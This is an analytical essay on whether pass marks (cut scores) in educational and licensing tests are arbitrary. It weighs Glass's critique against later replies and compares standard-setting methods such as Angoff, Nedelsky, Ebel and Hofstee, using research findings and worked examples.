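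Mager's spelling objective doesn't say which words students must spell. Until someone lists them, there can be no good reason to choose either 75 or 80 percent, since 80 percent is a low standard for "cat" and "dog" but a high one for "rhythm" and "conscience". It would be a little unfair to call Mager capricious, since he was showing teachers how to write an objective, not defending a particular number. But a teacher who adopted the objective as written would be setting a standard without a good reason for it.

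A teacher could repair it by listing 200 words that pupils will need next year and asking how many of them a pupil can miss and still keep up. Glass doubted that this kind of detail would help much, and his figures for "firm" and "girl" show that questions can vary in difficulty even under a narrow objective. That variation isn't a problem for a fixed list that the teacher reads out in full, because every pupil gets the same words. The teacher still has to judge how many correct words are enough, and 156 may be as defensible as 160.

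Glass called the number of errors allowed on a driving test "completely arbitrary" because he doubted that it affected road safety. He was complaining about underdetermination, and he considered only one kind of reason, the effect on safety. He imagined doubling or tripling the permitted errors, which would lower a 90 percent pass mark to about 80 or 70. Accident rates might not change, but a lack of evidence that laxer tests cause accidents is not evidence that they don't. Even if he was right about that range, few people would want to license someone who gets half the questions about right of way wrong, so there are reasons to rule out much of the scale. Nothing in the example suggests that the states chose their pass marks on a whim, and they clearly had the authority to choose them. Glass thus applied the word "completely" to the most defensible of the three standards.

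His claim about barbers and dentists doesn't fit neatly under any of the four complaints. A licensing board that sets its pass mark by how many new dentists the market needs has a reason for its choice and considers at least some of the consequences. The problem is that the public takes the pass mark as a sign of competence when it reflects labor policy. If the board's members are dentists who earn more when dentists are scarce, their standing to set labor policy is also doubtful.

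### Shepard's rejoinder

Shepard agreed that standard setting need not be thoughtless. She described the methods as ways of gathering information and drawing attention to the choices, so that the "necessarily arbitrary decisions" are as considered and logical as possible. But she argued that setting standards carefully does not refute Glass. Even a carefully set cut score has some error, and the people just above it are almost indistinguishable from the people just below. She also pointed out that judges with different expectations arrive at different standards, each defensible, so someone can always challenge the final cut score by proposing another. Careful work can eliminate capriciousness, but it may not narrow the choice to a single cut score.

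This seems right, and it limits what Popham's reply can achieve. The reply blocks the inference from "every cut score depends on judgment" to "every cut score is a whim". Glass sometimes encourages that inference, as when he remarks that counting backwards from 100 percent is "subject to whim and idiosyncrasy", but his main argument doesn't depend on it. His conclusion distinguished cut scores that are "blatantly arbitrary" from those that only rest on arbitrary premises, which already separates the liberal guy's two-thirds from a method like Angoff's. He objected to the more elaborate methods because judges disagree and the results can do a lot of damage. Good reasons for each judgment don't answer that objection unless they also bring the judges closer together or make the consequences milder.

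Suppose two careful panels would choose 60 and 70 percent for the same licensing exam. A candidate who scores 65 passes or fails depending on which panel the board appointed, and she may take little comfort in knowing that neither panel acted on a whim. She is still better off than the liberal guy's pupils, because the panel has written down its reasons. She can look for a mistake in them and appeal, and they probably rule out a cut score of 95 percent.

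In *Standard-setting methods as measurement processes*, Nichols, Twing and colleagues (2010) defended standard setting more ambitiously against the charge that it is "blatantly arbitrary". They argued that it is a form of measurement, much like testing a student, and that it measures the panelists' own idea of how a student at the threshold performs. On this view a cut score, unlike a whim, can be accurate or inaccurate, but only as a record of what the panelists think. A researcher could measure the liberal guy's idea of mastery precisely and still have no reason to apply it to anyone's pupils. Linn reports that specialists generally agree there is no "true" standard for the right method to find.

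## Drawing a line on a continuum

The main reason to doubt that a true cut score exists is that ability comes in degrees. Someone who types zero words per minute can't work as a typist, but Glass thought that for any minimum speed above zero, some people who typed more slowly would still be employed as typists.

Specialists who treated mastery as all or none rejected this premise. Shepard, following a 1976 review by Meskauskas, calls their models state models. Continuum models, by contrast, divide the scale only because someone needs a yes-or-no decision. Davis and Diamond stated the strictest version of the all-or-none view in 1974. They held that "partial mastery" is as self-contradictory as "partial uniqueness", so a master is someone who can answer every question in the domain.

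If they were right, cut scores would be much less arbitrary. Suppose masters of some small skill answer 95 percent of questions correctly, because they occasionally slip, and nonmasters guess among four options. On a ten-question test with a cut score of 7, about 1 master in 1,000 would fail and 3 or 4 nonmasters in 1,000 would pass. Moving the cut score to 6 or 8 would change hardly anyone's result. Scores on such a test would form two separate clumps. Scores on most real tests don't, so Glass's premise seems correct for anything but very small skills, and the dispute is about what follows from it.

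### What replaced the minimal lethal dose

*The Error of Determination of Toxicity* (Trevan, 1927) showed that the share of animals killed by a poison rises gradually with the dose. The term "minimal lethal dose", which Glass compared to minimal competence, implied instead that some dose is just enough to kill all or most animals of a species, while slightly smaller doses kill none. When Trevan injected mice with cocaine, a dose of 0.3 milligrams per 20 grams of body weight killed none of 20 animals, 0.6 milligrams killed 61 of 78, and 0.8 milligrams killed all 20. The dose certain to kill a mouse was nearly four times the dose that killed only an occasional one. For dysentery toxin, it was about twenty times as large. Different authors could therefore call different doses in that range the minimal lethal dose.

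Trevan proposed replacing the term with "median lethal dose", or LD50, the dose that kills half of a large group of animals. He added LD25 and LD75 for the doses that kill a quarter and three quarters.

Trevan had strong reasons to avoid defining the dose by 1 or 99 percent mortality, but little more than convenience to prefer 50 percent to 40. He wanted to describe the average animal, which could mean the mode, the median or the mean. For cocaine, the most common individual lethal dose was 0.439 milligrams, the median 0.490 and the mean 0.515. Trevan's figures imply that these doses would kill roughly 30, 50 and 60 percent of mice. He conceded that the mean was best in theory, but he could find the median without mapping the whole curve. He also wanted a dose that he could measure accurately with few animals. With groups of 30 mice, the error was smallest at 40 percent mortality and almost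 the same anywhere from 20 to 60. It became indefinitely large at the ends of the curve, because if every mouse dies, the experimenter learns only that the dose was above some point.

The toxicology example mostly supports Glass. Toxicologists gave up looking for a threshold, and their measurements improved. The LD50 doesn't separate safe doses from dangerous ones, so it is more like an average test score than a pass mark. It also isn't fixed by nature, since guinea pigs responded differently to diphtheria toxin in summer and winter, and the sensitivity of mice to insulin also varied. For substances like these, Trevan injected a second group of animals with a standard preparation and compared the two groups, much as Glass wanted educators to compare results instead of judging them in absolute terms.

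Glass's critics can answer that toxicologists kept asking how poisonous things are but replaced a confused term with a defined one, and that examiners could try the same. An examiner could report the score at which 80 percent of trainee typists turn out to do the job acceptably and call it C80. Research could estimate C80, but someone would still have to say why 80 percent is enough. Examiners also face a difficulty that toxicologists don't. A mouse is either dead or alive, but doing a job acceptably is a matter of degree, so examiners would have to set a standard for acceptable work before they could find C80.

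People did go back to drawing lines in toxicology. Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues (2021), in *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)*, report that LD50s are used to classify chemicals, but they doubt that the classes mean much, because one number can't convey the whole dose-response curve. Two poisons can have the same LD50 even if half that dose is harmless for one and kills a fifth of the animals for the other. Anyone deciding what dose to permit needs to know how deaths change with dose and how many deaths are tolerable. The LD50 doesn't provide either, but that doesn't justify permitting every dose.

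### Heaps and beards

The slow typist is a modern case of the sorites paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox*, historians usually credit the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts from a million grains of sand, which clearly make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

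The same reasoning can be applied to typing. Someone who types 80 words per minute is fast enough to be a secretary, and one word per minute less can't make the difference. Repeating that step eighty times leads to the conclusion that someone who types nothing is fast enough. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that such arguments come in pairs, one by subtraction and one by addition. We can also start from zero and add one word per minute at a time to "prove" that nobody is fast enough. Both conclusions are false, so the reasoning must be flawed, even though each step looks plausible. The lack of a sharp boundary therefore can't show that there is no difference between competent and incompetent typists.

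Philosophers disagree about where the mistake lies. On the epistemic theory, one of the three that Mahtani names, a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. On the degree theory, "she is competent" can be partly true. Supervaluationists hold that a vague statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making the vague word precise. A standard-setting panel could not derive its cut score from any of these theories. Supervaluationism probably comes closest to what panels do, since it treats a cut score as one of several acceptable ways to make "competent" precise. It also implies that some cut scores are unacceptable, because they would misclassify people who are clearly competent or clearly not.

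In 1982, Rowley gave educational measurement its own version of the ancient puzzle about how many hairs a man can have and still be bald. Rowley's version was about beards, and took the form of a satirical inside account of a "minimal-beardedness controversy". Livingston's one-page *Comment on Rowley's Paper* (1982) followed in the *Journal of Educational Measurement* that fall.

Both sides of the dispute can use the example of a beard. People can tell a bearded man from a clean-shaven one, even though nobody can say which hair turns stubble into a beard. The line is also easier to draw when it has a purpose. If a factory bans beards because they break the seal on a respirator, its managers can test how much stubble causes a leak without deciding what counts as a beard. Similarly, a panel can say little about how much arithmetic makes a person competent in general, but rather more about how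 much a nurse needs to work out a dose.

### Near neighbors and distant cases

Shepard accepted that pass-fail distinctions near a cut score have poor validity, but held that a good test can validly separate people well above the line from people well below it. The width of the range where distinctions are poor depends partly on the standard error of measurement. Suppose a test has a cut score of 70 and a standard error of 3. A person's true score is the average she would get over many equivalent versions of the test, and on any one day chance moves her result above or below it. If those errors follow a normal curve, someone with a true score of 69 passes about 37 percent of the time, because she passes whenever luck adds at least 1 point, a third of a standard error. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the panel had chosen 72 instead.

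| True score | Chance of passing, cut score 70 | Chance of passing, cut score 72 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.04% | Under 0.01% |
| 65 | 5% | 1% |
| 69 | 37% | 16% |
| 71 | 63% | 37% |
| 75 | 95% | 84% |
| 80 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

The test barely distinguishes a score of 69 from 71, but it almost never passes a 60 or fails an 80. If the reasons for a cut score support anything from 70 to 72, the choice within that range is arbitrary. That choice matters a great deal to someone at 71 but hardly affects people far from the line, such as those at 60 or 80.

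How reassuring this is depends on how many people are near the line. If true scores average 72 with a standard deviation of 8, about 28 percent of candidates are within 3 points of a cut score of 70. If they average 85 with the same standard deviation, only about 5 percent are. Glass's complaint therefore has much more force against an exam pitched at the level of its typical candidate than against a minimum competency test that most pupils pass easily.

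Measurement error is a different problem from vagueness, although both make the line look blurred. Making the test about four times as long would halve the standard error, and the person at 69 would then pass about 25 percent of the time instead of 37 percent. With a perfect test she would never pass, but she would be just as close in ability to the person at 71 as before, and the panel would have no better reason for choosing 70.

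### Choosing a point inside the range

One response is to stop claiming that the line marks a real boundary. NCME's *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025) quotes Cizek's 1993 definition of standard setting as "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that ends in a number. Cizek modeled this on due process in law. The definition doesn't assume that a true cut score exists, so the continuum premise can't refute it. The legal analogy is imperfect, though, because a fair trial is meant to establish whether the defendant did it, and a panel that chooses 70 over 71 has no such fact to find. The panel's procedure also has to include a way to settle on one number.

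Shepard's advice was to look at passing rates. Judges usually find a wide range of credible standards, she wrote, and within it the sensible course is to ask directly how many people should pass. Hofstee had proposed a way of doing this in 1980, which asks judges for four numbers:

- the highest cut score they would require, which would satisfy them even if every student reached it at the first attempt;
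- the lowest cut score they would accept, even if no student reached it;
- the highest failure rate they would accept;
- the lowest failure rate they would accept.

The last number might seem to be zero, but Hofstee warned that the next year's students would quickly adapt to such leniency.

Suppose the judges would accept a cut score between 60 and 75 and a failure rate between 5 and 30 percent. On a graph of failure rate against cut score, a straight line runs from a 30 percent failure rate at a cut score of 60 to a 5 percent failure rate at 75. The actual results form a rising curve, because more students fail as the cut score goes up. The cut score is set where the line and the curve cross, which is at 66 for these invented results.

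| Cut score | Failure rate on the judges' line | Students who would fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 30% | 8% |
| 63 | 25% | 13% |
| 66 | 20% | 20% |
| 69 | 15% | 29% |
| 75 | 5% | 50% |

In a weaker year, when 25 percent of students score below 63, the line and the curve cross at 63. A student with 64 would then pass, although she would have failed with the same score the year before. This is a drawback of letting results influence the standard, and the judges' limits only restrict how far the standard can move. If more than 30 percent of students score below 60, the line and the curve never cross, and the judges have to abandon one of their limits.

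Hofstee's method still relies on judgment. Its judges make four judgments, whereas Angoff's panel ends with one number. People who care about content and people who worry about mass failure can both see where the method uses their views. The judges need a way to choose the two score limits, and in a 1987 dissertation Robert Korte compared four, including Angoff's method, on a city school district's graduation tests. A guide from AMEE, a medical education association, calls Angoff's method the most popular but finds the flexibility of Hofstee's more acceptable.

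A cut score can also be set by convention. A fixed percentage is a poor convention if the difficulty of the test varies. Cohen-Schotanus and van der Vleuten (2010), in *A standard setting method with the best performing students*, kept the fixed percentage but applied it to the best students' score. If the percentage is 60 and the best students get 90 out of 100, the pass mark is 54. On a harder paper where they get 80, it drops to 48. The 60 percent is still a convention, and the method works only if the best students are about equally good every year, which is easier to believe of a large medical school than of a class of twelve.

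The most general defense of choosing when no reason favors any one option comes from administrative law. American courts strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, Vermeule (2015) distinguishes first-order reasons, which favor one option over the others, from second-order reasons, which favor making some choice. An agency can have excellent second-order reasons and no first-order ones. In that case, he argues, an arbitrary choice is rational and the courts should let it stand.

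In Vermeule's best example, the secretary of the interior had to decide whether to list the flat-tailed horned lizard as a threatened species. Biologists had estimated its numbers by counting droppings, but both sides in the case now considered that method discredited, and a newer method had not yet produced reliable figures. The secretary found that the lizards were surviving in most of their range, and an appeals court rejected the finding for lack of evidence. Vermeule objects that the evidence for the opposite finding was just as weak. He treats this symmetry as a sign that no reasons remain for choosing one finding over the other, since a court could overturn either decision on the same ground.

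The sign is useful for cut scores. A candidate who complains that nobody has shown why the pass mark is 66 and not 65 could make the same complaint about 65 and 64. That wouldn't be true of a pass mark of 95, because there would be particular reasons against it. Vermeule's lizard case differs in that there was a true number of lizards, which better fieldwork might have revealed, whereas no research will reveal the exact score at which competence begins. This difference probably strengthens his point, since the panel has even less to gain by waiting. But his argument also needs a second-order reason. A licensing board has one because it must accept or reject each applicant, but the National Assessment certifies nobody and would need a different one.

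Vermeule lists several ways for an agency to choose once it has run out of reasons: keep the status quo, assume that the future will resemble the present, follow what others do, or flip a coin. For a cut score, keeping last year's standard holds candidates from different years to the same requirement. Copying others is riskier, because if everyone copies, their agreement carries no information. Cut scores of 70 and 80 percent may have become popular in schools this way. A coin flip between 65 and 66 is impartial if the panel flips before anyone sees the scores.

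A panel can still be at fault for stopping its search for reasons too early. Vermeule agrees with a court that made the National Park Service study the effects of extra cruise ships in Glacier Bay, because cheap studies could have reduced the uncertainty. By the same standard, Florida couldn't have defended its 70 percent cut score without first checking how hard the questions were. Vermeule also concedes that an agency may claim uncertainty to hide a bad motive. A board of dentists that chose a cut score of 66 over 65 to limit competition could claim that it had no reason to prefer either. He suggests that courts ask agencies to state clearly when they have run out of reasons, since an agency that will face the same judges again would risk its reputation by lying.

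Richard Murphy, in a review in Jotwell (2015), raises the possibility that the legal habit of giving reasons for everything, even where no real reasons exist, has benefits that such candor would undermine. A student who fails by one point may accept the result more easily if she believes that 66 means something. But she would then also believe that the examiners had found her incompetent, when they had found only that she scored just below a line they could have drawn slightly lower.

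## What disagreement between methods and judges shows

Glass's third premise was that a cut score could change a lot if different people set it, or if the same people used another method. He had one experiment to go on in 1976, and researchers have since run many more. Some compared the cut scores that different methods produce. Others compared the average cut scores of different panels, or those of individual judges on the same panel. These three kinds of comparison have given different results, and they bear on Glass's argument in different ways.

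### Eight judges and two pass marks

Andrew and Hecht took eight judges from a committee that had written questions for a national certifying exam. The judges met twice to set a standard for 180 four-option questions, once by Nedelsky's method and once by Ebel's. Andrew and Hecht balanced the order of the methods and the halves of the test so that practice and memory could not explain the result. The judges required a minimally competent person to answer 69 percent of the questions correctly (about 124) by Ebel's method, but only 46 percent (about 83) by Nedelsky's.

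Glass had no examinees' scores, so he modeled them to estimate how many examinees would pass at each mark. He assumed that half the examinees could answer the average question, which gives a mean of 90. He also assumed that scores ran from 45, the result of blind guessing, to a perfect 180, and that this range covered six standard deviations, which makes one standard deviation (180 − 45)/6 = 22.5. On a normal curve with that mean and spread, about 7 percent of examinees would pass by Ebel's standard and 63 percent by Nedelsky's.

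These pass rates come from assumptions rather than observation, and the assumptions are slightly inconsistent. The middle of a range from 45 to 180 is 112.5, not 90. People who have finished their professional training might also average well above half marks. The table keeps Glass's standard deviation and changes only the mean.

| Assumed mean score | Would pass at 69% correct | Would pass at 46% correct |
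| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 (Glass's figure) | 6% | 63% |
| 112.5 | 30% | 91% |
| 135 | 68% | 99% |

The pass rates depend heavily on the assumed mean, so the 7 and 63 percent figures should not be treated as findings. But the gap between the two standards is large in every row, and Glass's argument depends on that gap.

In Skakun and Kling's 1980 comparison, which didn't depend on a model, the choice of method doubled the number of failures. Shepard reports that 23 percent of the candidates for a general surgery exam failed by the Nedelsky cut score and 46 percent by a variant of Ebel's method.

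### Larger collections of comparisons

In 1989 the measurement specialist Richard Jaeger compiled 32 cases in which researchers had set standards for the same test by different methods. For each test he divided the highest failure rate by the lowest. According to Linn, the ratios ran from 1.00 to 29.75, with a median of 2.74, so the strictest method typically produced a failure rate almost three times that of the most lenient.

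One of Jaeger's sources was a 1981 Kansas study in which Poggio, Glasnapp and Eros had a separate sample of teachers use each of four methods. For an eighth-grade reading test with 60 questions, the four cut scores were 28, 39, 43 and 48. Just over 2 percent of pupils would have failed at the lowest and about 29 percent at the highest. The highest cut score is 1.7 times the lowest, but its failure rate is about 14 times as high. Failure ratios can look dramatic when few people fail, because a rise from 1 to 3 percent gives the same ratio as a rise from 20 to 60 percent.

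Jaeger's ratios have another weakness. The higher figure is always on top, so the ratio can't fall below 1, and it doesn't show which method was stricter. Bontempo, Marks and Karabatsos (1998), in *A Meta-Analytic Assessment Of Empirical Differences In Standard Setting Procedures*, tried to find out whether some methods are consistently stricter than others. They gathered 92 comparisons from ten studies and used Angoff's method as the baseline. Their measure was

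Δ = (C − C_A) / S_A,

where C is the cut score by the other method, C_A is the cut score by Angoff's, and S_A is the standard deviation of the Angoff cut score. (The formula comes from Glass, who is better known outside education for his work on combining studies statistically.) If an Angoff panel averages 60 with a standard deviation of 8, a Nedelsky cut score of 50 gives a Δ of −1.25.

Δ averaged almost exactly zero over all 92 comparisons because high and low results cancelled out, so the average is weak evidence that the methods agree. Nedelsky's cut scores were on average more than one standard deviation below Angoff's. Cut scores from the borderline-group method, which takes the median score of examinees whom teachers consider marginal, were on average more than one standard deviation above Angoff's.

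The results also varied so much from study to study that Bontempo and colleagues reanalyzed them with a model that allows for such variation. In that analysis, only Jaeger's method differed significantly from Angoff's. They concluded that cut scores vary at least as much within a method as between methods, and that a testing organization could therefore choose a method for convenience.

That conclusion is probably too strong. For Nedelsky's method, the second model put the average Δ at −1.23, with an interval from −3.61 to 1.15. The interval seems to describe where a single new comparison might fall, not how uncertain the average is. The 29 Nedelsky comparisons came from eight studies, and even if each study counts only once, an average of −1.23 is clearly below zero. This suggests that Nedelsky's method usually gives a lower cut score than Angoff's and sometimes a higher one, but nobody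 can predict the difference on a particular exam.

Jaeger drew the opposite practical lesson from the same kind of data. He called the choice of method "critical" and advised using several. Kentucky used three in 2000 for 18 new state tests. One method rated 56.5 percent of elementary pupils proficient or better in reading, the second 29.4 percent, and the third 15.3 percent. Committees of teachers then saw all three results and recommended a cut score that 57.2 percent of pupils reached, close to the most lenient result. Using several methods let the committees see how widely the results varied, but they still had to choose the cut score.

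Newer studies still find that different methods produce different cut scores. *Comparison of Standard Setting Procedures to Establish Defensible Passing Standards* (2025) describes four methods applied to one test of clinical skills. Their cut scores differed by as much as 20.2 percent, more than earlier comparisons in the health professions had found.

### Panels that agree and judges who don't

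Two panels using the same method often reach similar averages. Andrew and Hecht found this too, though Glass's account of their experiment doesn't mention it. Shepard warned against treating similar averages as evidence of consensus. If two panels are large enough and drawn at random from the same pool of judges, their averages will be close however much the judges disagree.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all qualified judges would set the pass mark at 50 percent and the other half at 90. A panel with 50 judges of each sort averages 70, with a standard error of 2 points. A second panel of 100, drawn at random, will almost certainly average between 65 and 75. The two panels agree closely on a pass mark that none of their 200 members would choose.

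Real panels are less divided than that, but Shepard found that the judges within a panel differed considerably in every study that reported their individual cut scores. In 1975, the nine judges on a social studies panel rated exercises for the National Assessment using five bands, from "less than 20%" correct to "more than 80%". According to the project's report, they agreed more often than not but sometimes spread their answers over all five bands. Even that agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the panel put about 85 percent of the exercises in the top two bands, and two judges who picked bands at random in the panel's proportions would have agreed nearly 40 percent of the time.

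Organizers can narrow the spread among judges by showing them each other's figures. *Procedures for Eliciting and Using Judgments of the Value of Observed Behaviors*, Jaeger and Keller-McNulty's paper on job tests for the American military, describes a teachers' exam for which judges reconsidered their first estimates. The average standard fell on four of the eight subtests and rose on the other four, but the judges moved closer together on all eight. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty doubted that judges become better informed by seeing colleagues' numbers without the reasons for them. People tend to move toward the middle of a group, so judges may agree more closely after discussion as much out of politeness as because they were persuaded.

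Discussion also makes it harder to tell how much the result depended on the panel. Linn points out that once the judges have influenced each other, the spread of their final estimates no longer shows how much another panel's result might have differed. The session leader may also have influenced every judge, and no statistic from that panel would reveal it. Linn wanted researchers to convene independent panels of equally qualified judges, with equally competent leaders and identical instructions, and compare the results.

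Clauser, Margolis and Clauser (2014), in *An Examination of the Replicability of Angoff Standard Setting Results*, used three panels for each of six exams. The choice of panel hardly mattered on two exams, but it accounted for a large part of the error in the cut score on the other four. This doesn't show that the pass marks were far apart, because the total error may have been small. It does show that the spread within a single panel understates the uncertainty, and Clauser and colleagues advise treating that spread as a lower bound.

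Other studies have found more agreement between judges. *Consistency of Angoff-Based Standard-Setting Judgments* (Tannenbaum and Kannan, 2015) covered nine licensing tests for educators, each with two independent panels of 14 to 23 judges, and the two panels' pass marks barely differed. In *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests*, Ho, Abu Kassim and colleagues (2025) split twelve judges into two equal groups. The groups' standards matched for short written answers but not for multiple-choice questions. Ho and colleagues suggest that plausible wrong options make it hard to predict how a borderline candidate will do. But in a group of six, one unusually strict judge can move the average a lot.

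So the evidence supports Glass's premise better for methods than for panels. Two sizable panels of similar people using the same method will often set similar cut scores, but panels from different backgrounds may not. In 1980 Jaeger and three colleagues asked separate panels of teachers, school administrators and counselors to set standards for a North Carolina test. Depending on the panel, the share of pupils who would have failed ranged from 9 to 30 percent in reading and from 14.4 to 71.1 percent in mathematics.

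### Hambleton's different definitions

Hambleton replied to Glass in 1978 that disagreement between methods doesn't show that they are invalid. He argued that each method defines mastery differently, and that the differences in their results are predictable from those definitions.

Nedelsky described his borderline students more by certain misjudgments they could avoid than by what they know, an "absence of ignorance" standard. Ebel's judges estimate how much a barely qualified applicant would get right. A board that wanted only to keep out the grossly ignorant could reasonably prefer the lower cut score from Nedelsky's method.

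But some of the difference comes from arithmetic. On a four-option question, a Nedelsky judge can give only a probability of 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 or 1. The judge in Shepard's example gave a borderline examinee an 80 percent chance on each of ten questions, which made the cut score 8 by Angoff's method. The same judge would have to choose between 5 and 10 by Nedelsky's method, and judges are reluctant to give a probability of 1, which would mean that every borderline examinee gets the question right. The likely result is 5, although the judge's idea of competence hasn't changed. Brennan and Lockwood (1980), in *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, thought this restriction serious enough to question whether Nedelsky's method should be used in some settings.

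Nedelsky's own correction for leniency would have closed little of the gap between the two standards. His rule of thumb adds about 0.45 times the square root of the number of questions, or about 6 points on a 180-question test. Even if Andrew and Hecht's judges had not already applied it, it would have closed only about 3 of the 23 percentage points.

Hambleton's reply also requires the differences between methods to be predictable. Livingston and Zieky's *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods* tested this in schools, and some of its results fit his reply. The borderline-group and contrasting-groups methods gave similar results when teachers named about as many masters as nonmasters, and different results when they did not. The Nedelsky and Angoff methods gave inconsistent results from school to school, which agrees with the wide scatter in the 92 comparisons. A difference that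 varies this much is hard to attribute to a definition.

Even if every method has its own definition of mastery, Shepard argued, the people who use the results can't see it. A measurement specialist can work out from the formulas that the methods imply different ideas of competence, but a school board only gets a list of pupils who are "competent" and pupils who are not, and can't tell which idea it has adopted. Different results are acceptable if the tests are meant to measure different things and have different labels, but results that share a label have to agree.

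Labels have caused the same kind of trouble since. Linn reports that 24, 40 and 55 percent of American fourth-graders were "proficient" in reading by the standards of three commercial test publishers, and 31 percent by the National Assessment's standard. All four standards came from careful and expensive procedures. Colorado reported pupils' results to parents in four levels, one of them "partially proficient". When a federal law in 2001 began to penalize schools with too few proficient pupils, the state merged that level with the one above it and called both "proficient" in its federal figures, but kept "partially proficient" on the reports to parents.

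Shepard's argument seems stronger than Hambleton's. Her point is about what a result tells people, and Hambleton's reply would answer it only if pass marks were reported with their definitions of mastery. A board could do this by announcing that a license means "makes no gross errors" instead of "competent". The reply also covers only disagreement between methods. When three panels apply one method to one test and the highest and lowest failure rates are 57 points apart, the method's definition of mastery can't be the reason.

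### Whether there is a true cut score

How much this disagreement matters depends partly on whether there is a correct standard for the judges to find. Many early researchers assumed there was. Jaeger, whom Cizek quotes, wrote that they treated a standard much like a population parameter, such as the average height of a country's adults, for which there is a "right answer". If they were right and two panels choose 60 and 70, at least one panel is wrong. A larger sample of judges should then get closer to the truth, unless they all err in the same direction.

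By the 1980s a growing number of specialists had given up the idea that a correct cut score exists. Shepard wrote in 1984 that the standard is "a psychological construct in the judges' minds". Jaeger agreed in 1989 that there is no right answer, "except, perhaps, in the minds of those providing judgment". Kaftandjieva counted more than 60 methods in *Methods for Setting Cut Scores in Criterion-referenced Achievement Tests* (2010) and held that a standard is simply a summary of the opinions of whoever has the authority to set it. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* (2026) still accepts that there is no "gold standard" for a pass mark and that the number depends on the method and the panel.

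If there is no true cut score, a panel that chooses 60 and a panel that chooses 70 can both be reporting accurately what their members think, because different people can have different standards. The 23-point gap that Andrew and Hecht found is harder to accept, because the same eight judges used both methods. If each judge had a standard in mind and kept it between the meetings, at least one of the methods measured it wrongly. The other possibility is that the judges had no settled standard, and each method helped to create the one it was meant to measure.

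Researchers can therefore detect some errors without knowing any true cut score. In the bookmark method, judges receive a booklet with the questions in order of difficulty and mark the place where a borderline examinee would stop being likely enough to answer correctly. The calculation of the cut score allows for how hard the questions are, so the choice of booklet should not affect the result. *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* reports that cut scores differed systematically when experts used booklets of different difficulty, which means some of the result came from the booklet and not from the experts' standard.

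Judges have to decide who counts as a borderline examinee and then estimate how that person would do on the test. The second task has a right answer. Jaeger and Keller-McNulty note that if a panel's probabilities in Angoff's method were correct, they would add up to the average score of real minimally competent examinees. A researcher who could identify such people could check the probabilities by testing them. The same person could not be expected to get both 69 percent and 46 percent of Andrew and Hecht's questions right, so if the judges pictured the same person both times, at least one of their estimates was wrong. If they pictured different people, Hambleton's reply applies.

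This also explains how specialists can deny that a true cut score exists and still study accuracy. Subkoviak, Kane and Duncan (2002) compared the Angoff and Nedelsky methods. They pointed out that a lower pass mark can be called less accurate only if there is a "correct" mark to compare it with, so they designed an experiment that supplied one. *Insights into the Angoff method* describes simulated panels whose cut scores could be checked against a true value that the researchers had set in advance. It concludes that about fifteen judges give a reliable and valid cut score for a test of 80 questions or more. That is useful advice about averaging out judges' mistakes, but a licensing board has no true value to start from.

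Some cut scores are clearly wrong, even though there is no single correct one. New Jersey's eleventh-grade mathematics standard, which every pupil passed, was useless in a program meant to find pupils who lacked basic skills. Koffler, who reported it, considered it unacceptable. A possible explanation, from Shepard, is that many of the weakest pupils had already dropped out, so those whom teachers named as nonmasters would have counted as marginal in an earlier grade. Experts have also set implausibly high standards. Schoon, Gullion and Ferrara wrote in 1979 that their committees, using the Ebel and Nedelsky methods, often set levels that more than half the candidates would have failed, although all the candidates had completed accredited programs and supervised field work.

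Better estimates can't settle a disagreement about who should pass, and the North Carolina panels probably disagreed about this. In the method that Jaeger developed for high school competency tests, judges say for each question whether every pupil who gets a diploma should be able to answer it. They decide what to demand of pupils, and don't have to imagine a borderline examinee or predict how pupils will do. If the three panels worked this way, more data on the pupils' abilities could have shown each panel how many would fail, and some judges might have changed their minds. But the data could not have shown that the panel whose standard would fail 14 percent was right and the one whose standard would fail 71 percent was wrong.

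## Whether an imperfect standard is better than none

A state whose panels disagree about the pass mark still has to decide who gets a diploma. The second main reply to Glass started from the need to make such decisions. Glass reports a conversation in which Michael Scriven conceded that the existing methods were distressingly arbitrary. But Scriven held that arbitrary standards were better than none, because having none would lead to more injustice and ineptitude. Shepard finds the same reply in the 1978 articles by Scriven, Popham and Hambleton.

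Emrick had taken a similar view in 1971, in the paper where he found no convenient justification for IPI's 85 percent minimum. He suspected that a score of 60 percent might show mastery of some skills, while others needed 90 percent or more. He accepted the need for a criterion and questioned only where to set it for each skill. Glass answered that the issue was whether to have one at all. He doubted that making a decision more exact always improves it, and thought that with cut scores "nothing may be safer and better than an arbitrary something".

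The two sides partly had different alternatives to a cut score in mind. The National Assessment certifies nobody, so it can do without one. A nursing board without a cut score would have to license every applicant, license none, or choose among them in some other way, such as by interview. Interviewers would probably apply their own standards, which nobody could inspect. Scriven's reply is convincing for the nursing board but weak for the National Assessment.

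### What the reply assumes

Shepard called the reply compelling but thought it might not hold in every case. If people are going to make pass-fail decisions anyway, she wrote, good test information will improve those decisions even with an arbitrary cut score, especially if they would otherwise decide just as arbitrarily and with less thought. But the test must be valid for the decision, there must be evidence that people would make the decision without the test, and the benefits of the standard must outweigh the harm of misclassifying people.

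This invented example shows how arbitrary a cut score can be and still be better than none. The test has a standard error of 3 points, and candidates' true scores average 72, with a standard deviation of 8. The table gives the share of candidates who get a false pass or a false fail, depending on whether the job requires a true score of 70 or only 60.

| Policy | Wrong decisions if the job requires 70 | Wrong decisions if the job requires 60 |
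| --- | --- | --- |
| Pass everyone | 40% | 7% |
| Cut score 60 | 32% | 4% |
| Cut score 65 | 20% | 14% |
| Cut score 70 | 11% | 34% |
| Cut score 75 | 24% | 57% |
| Cut score 80 | 42% | 76% |

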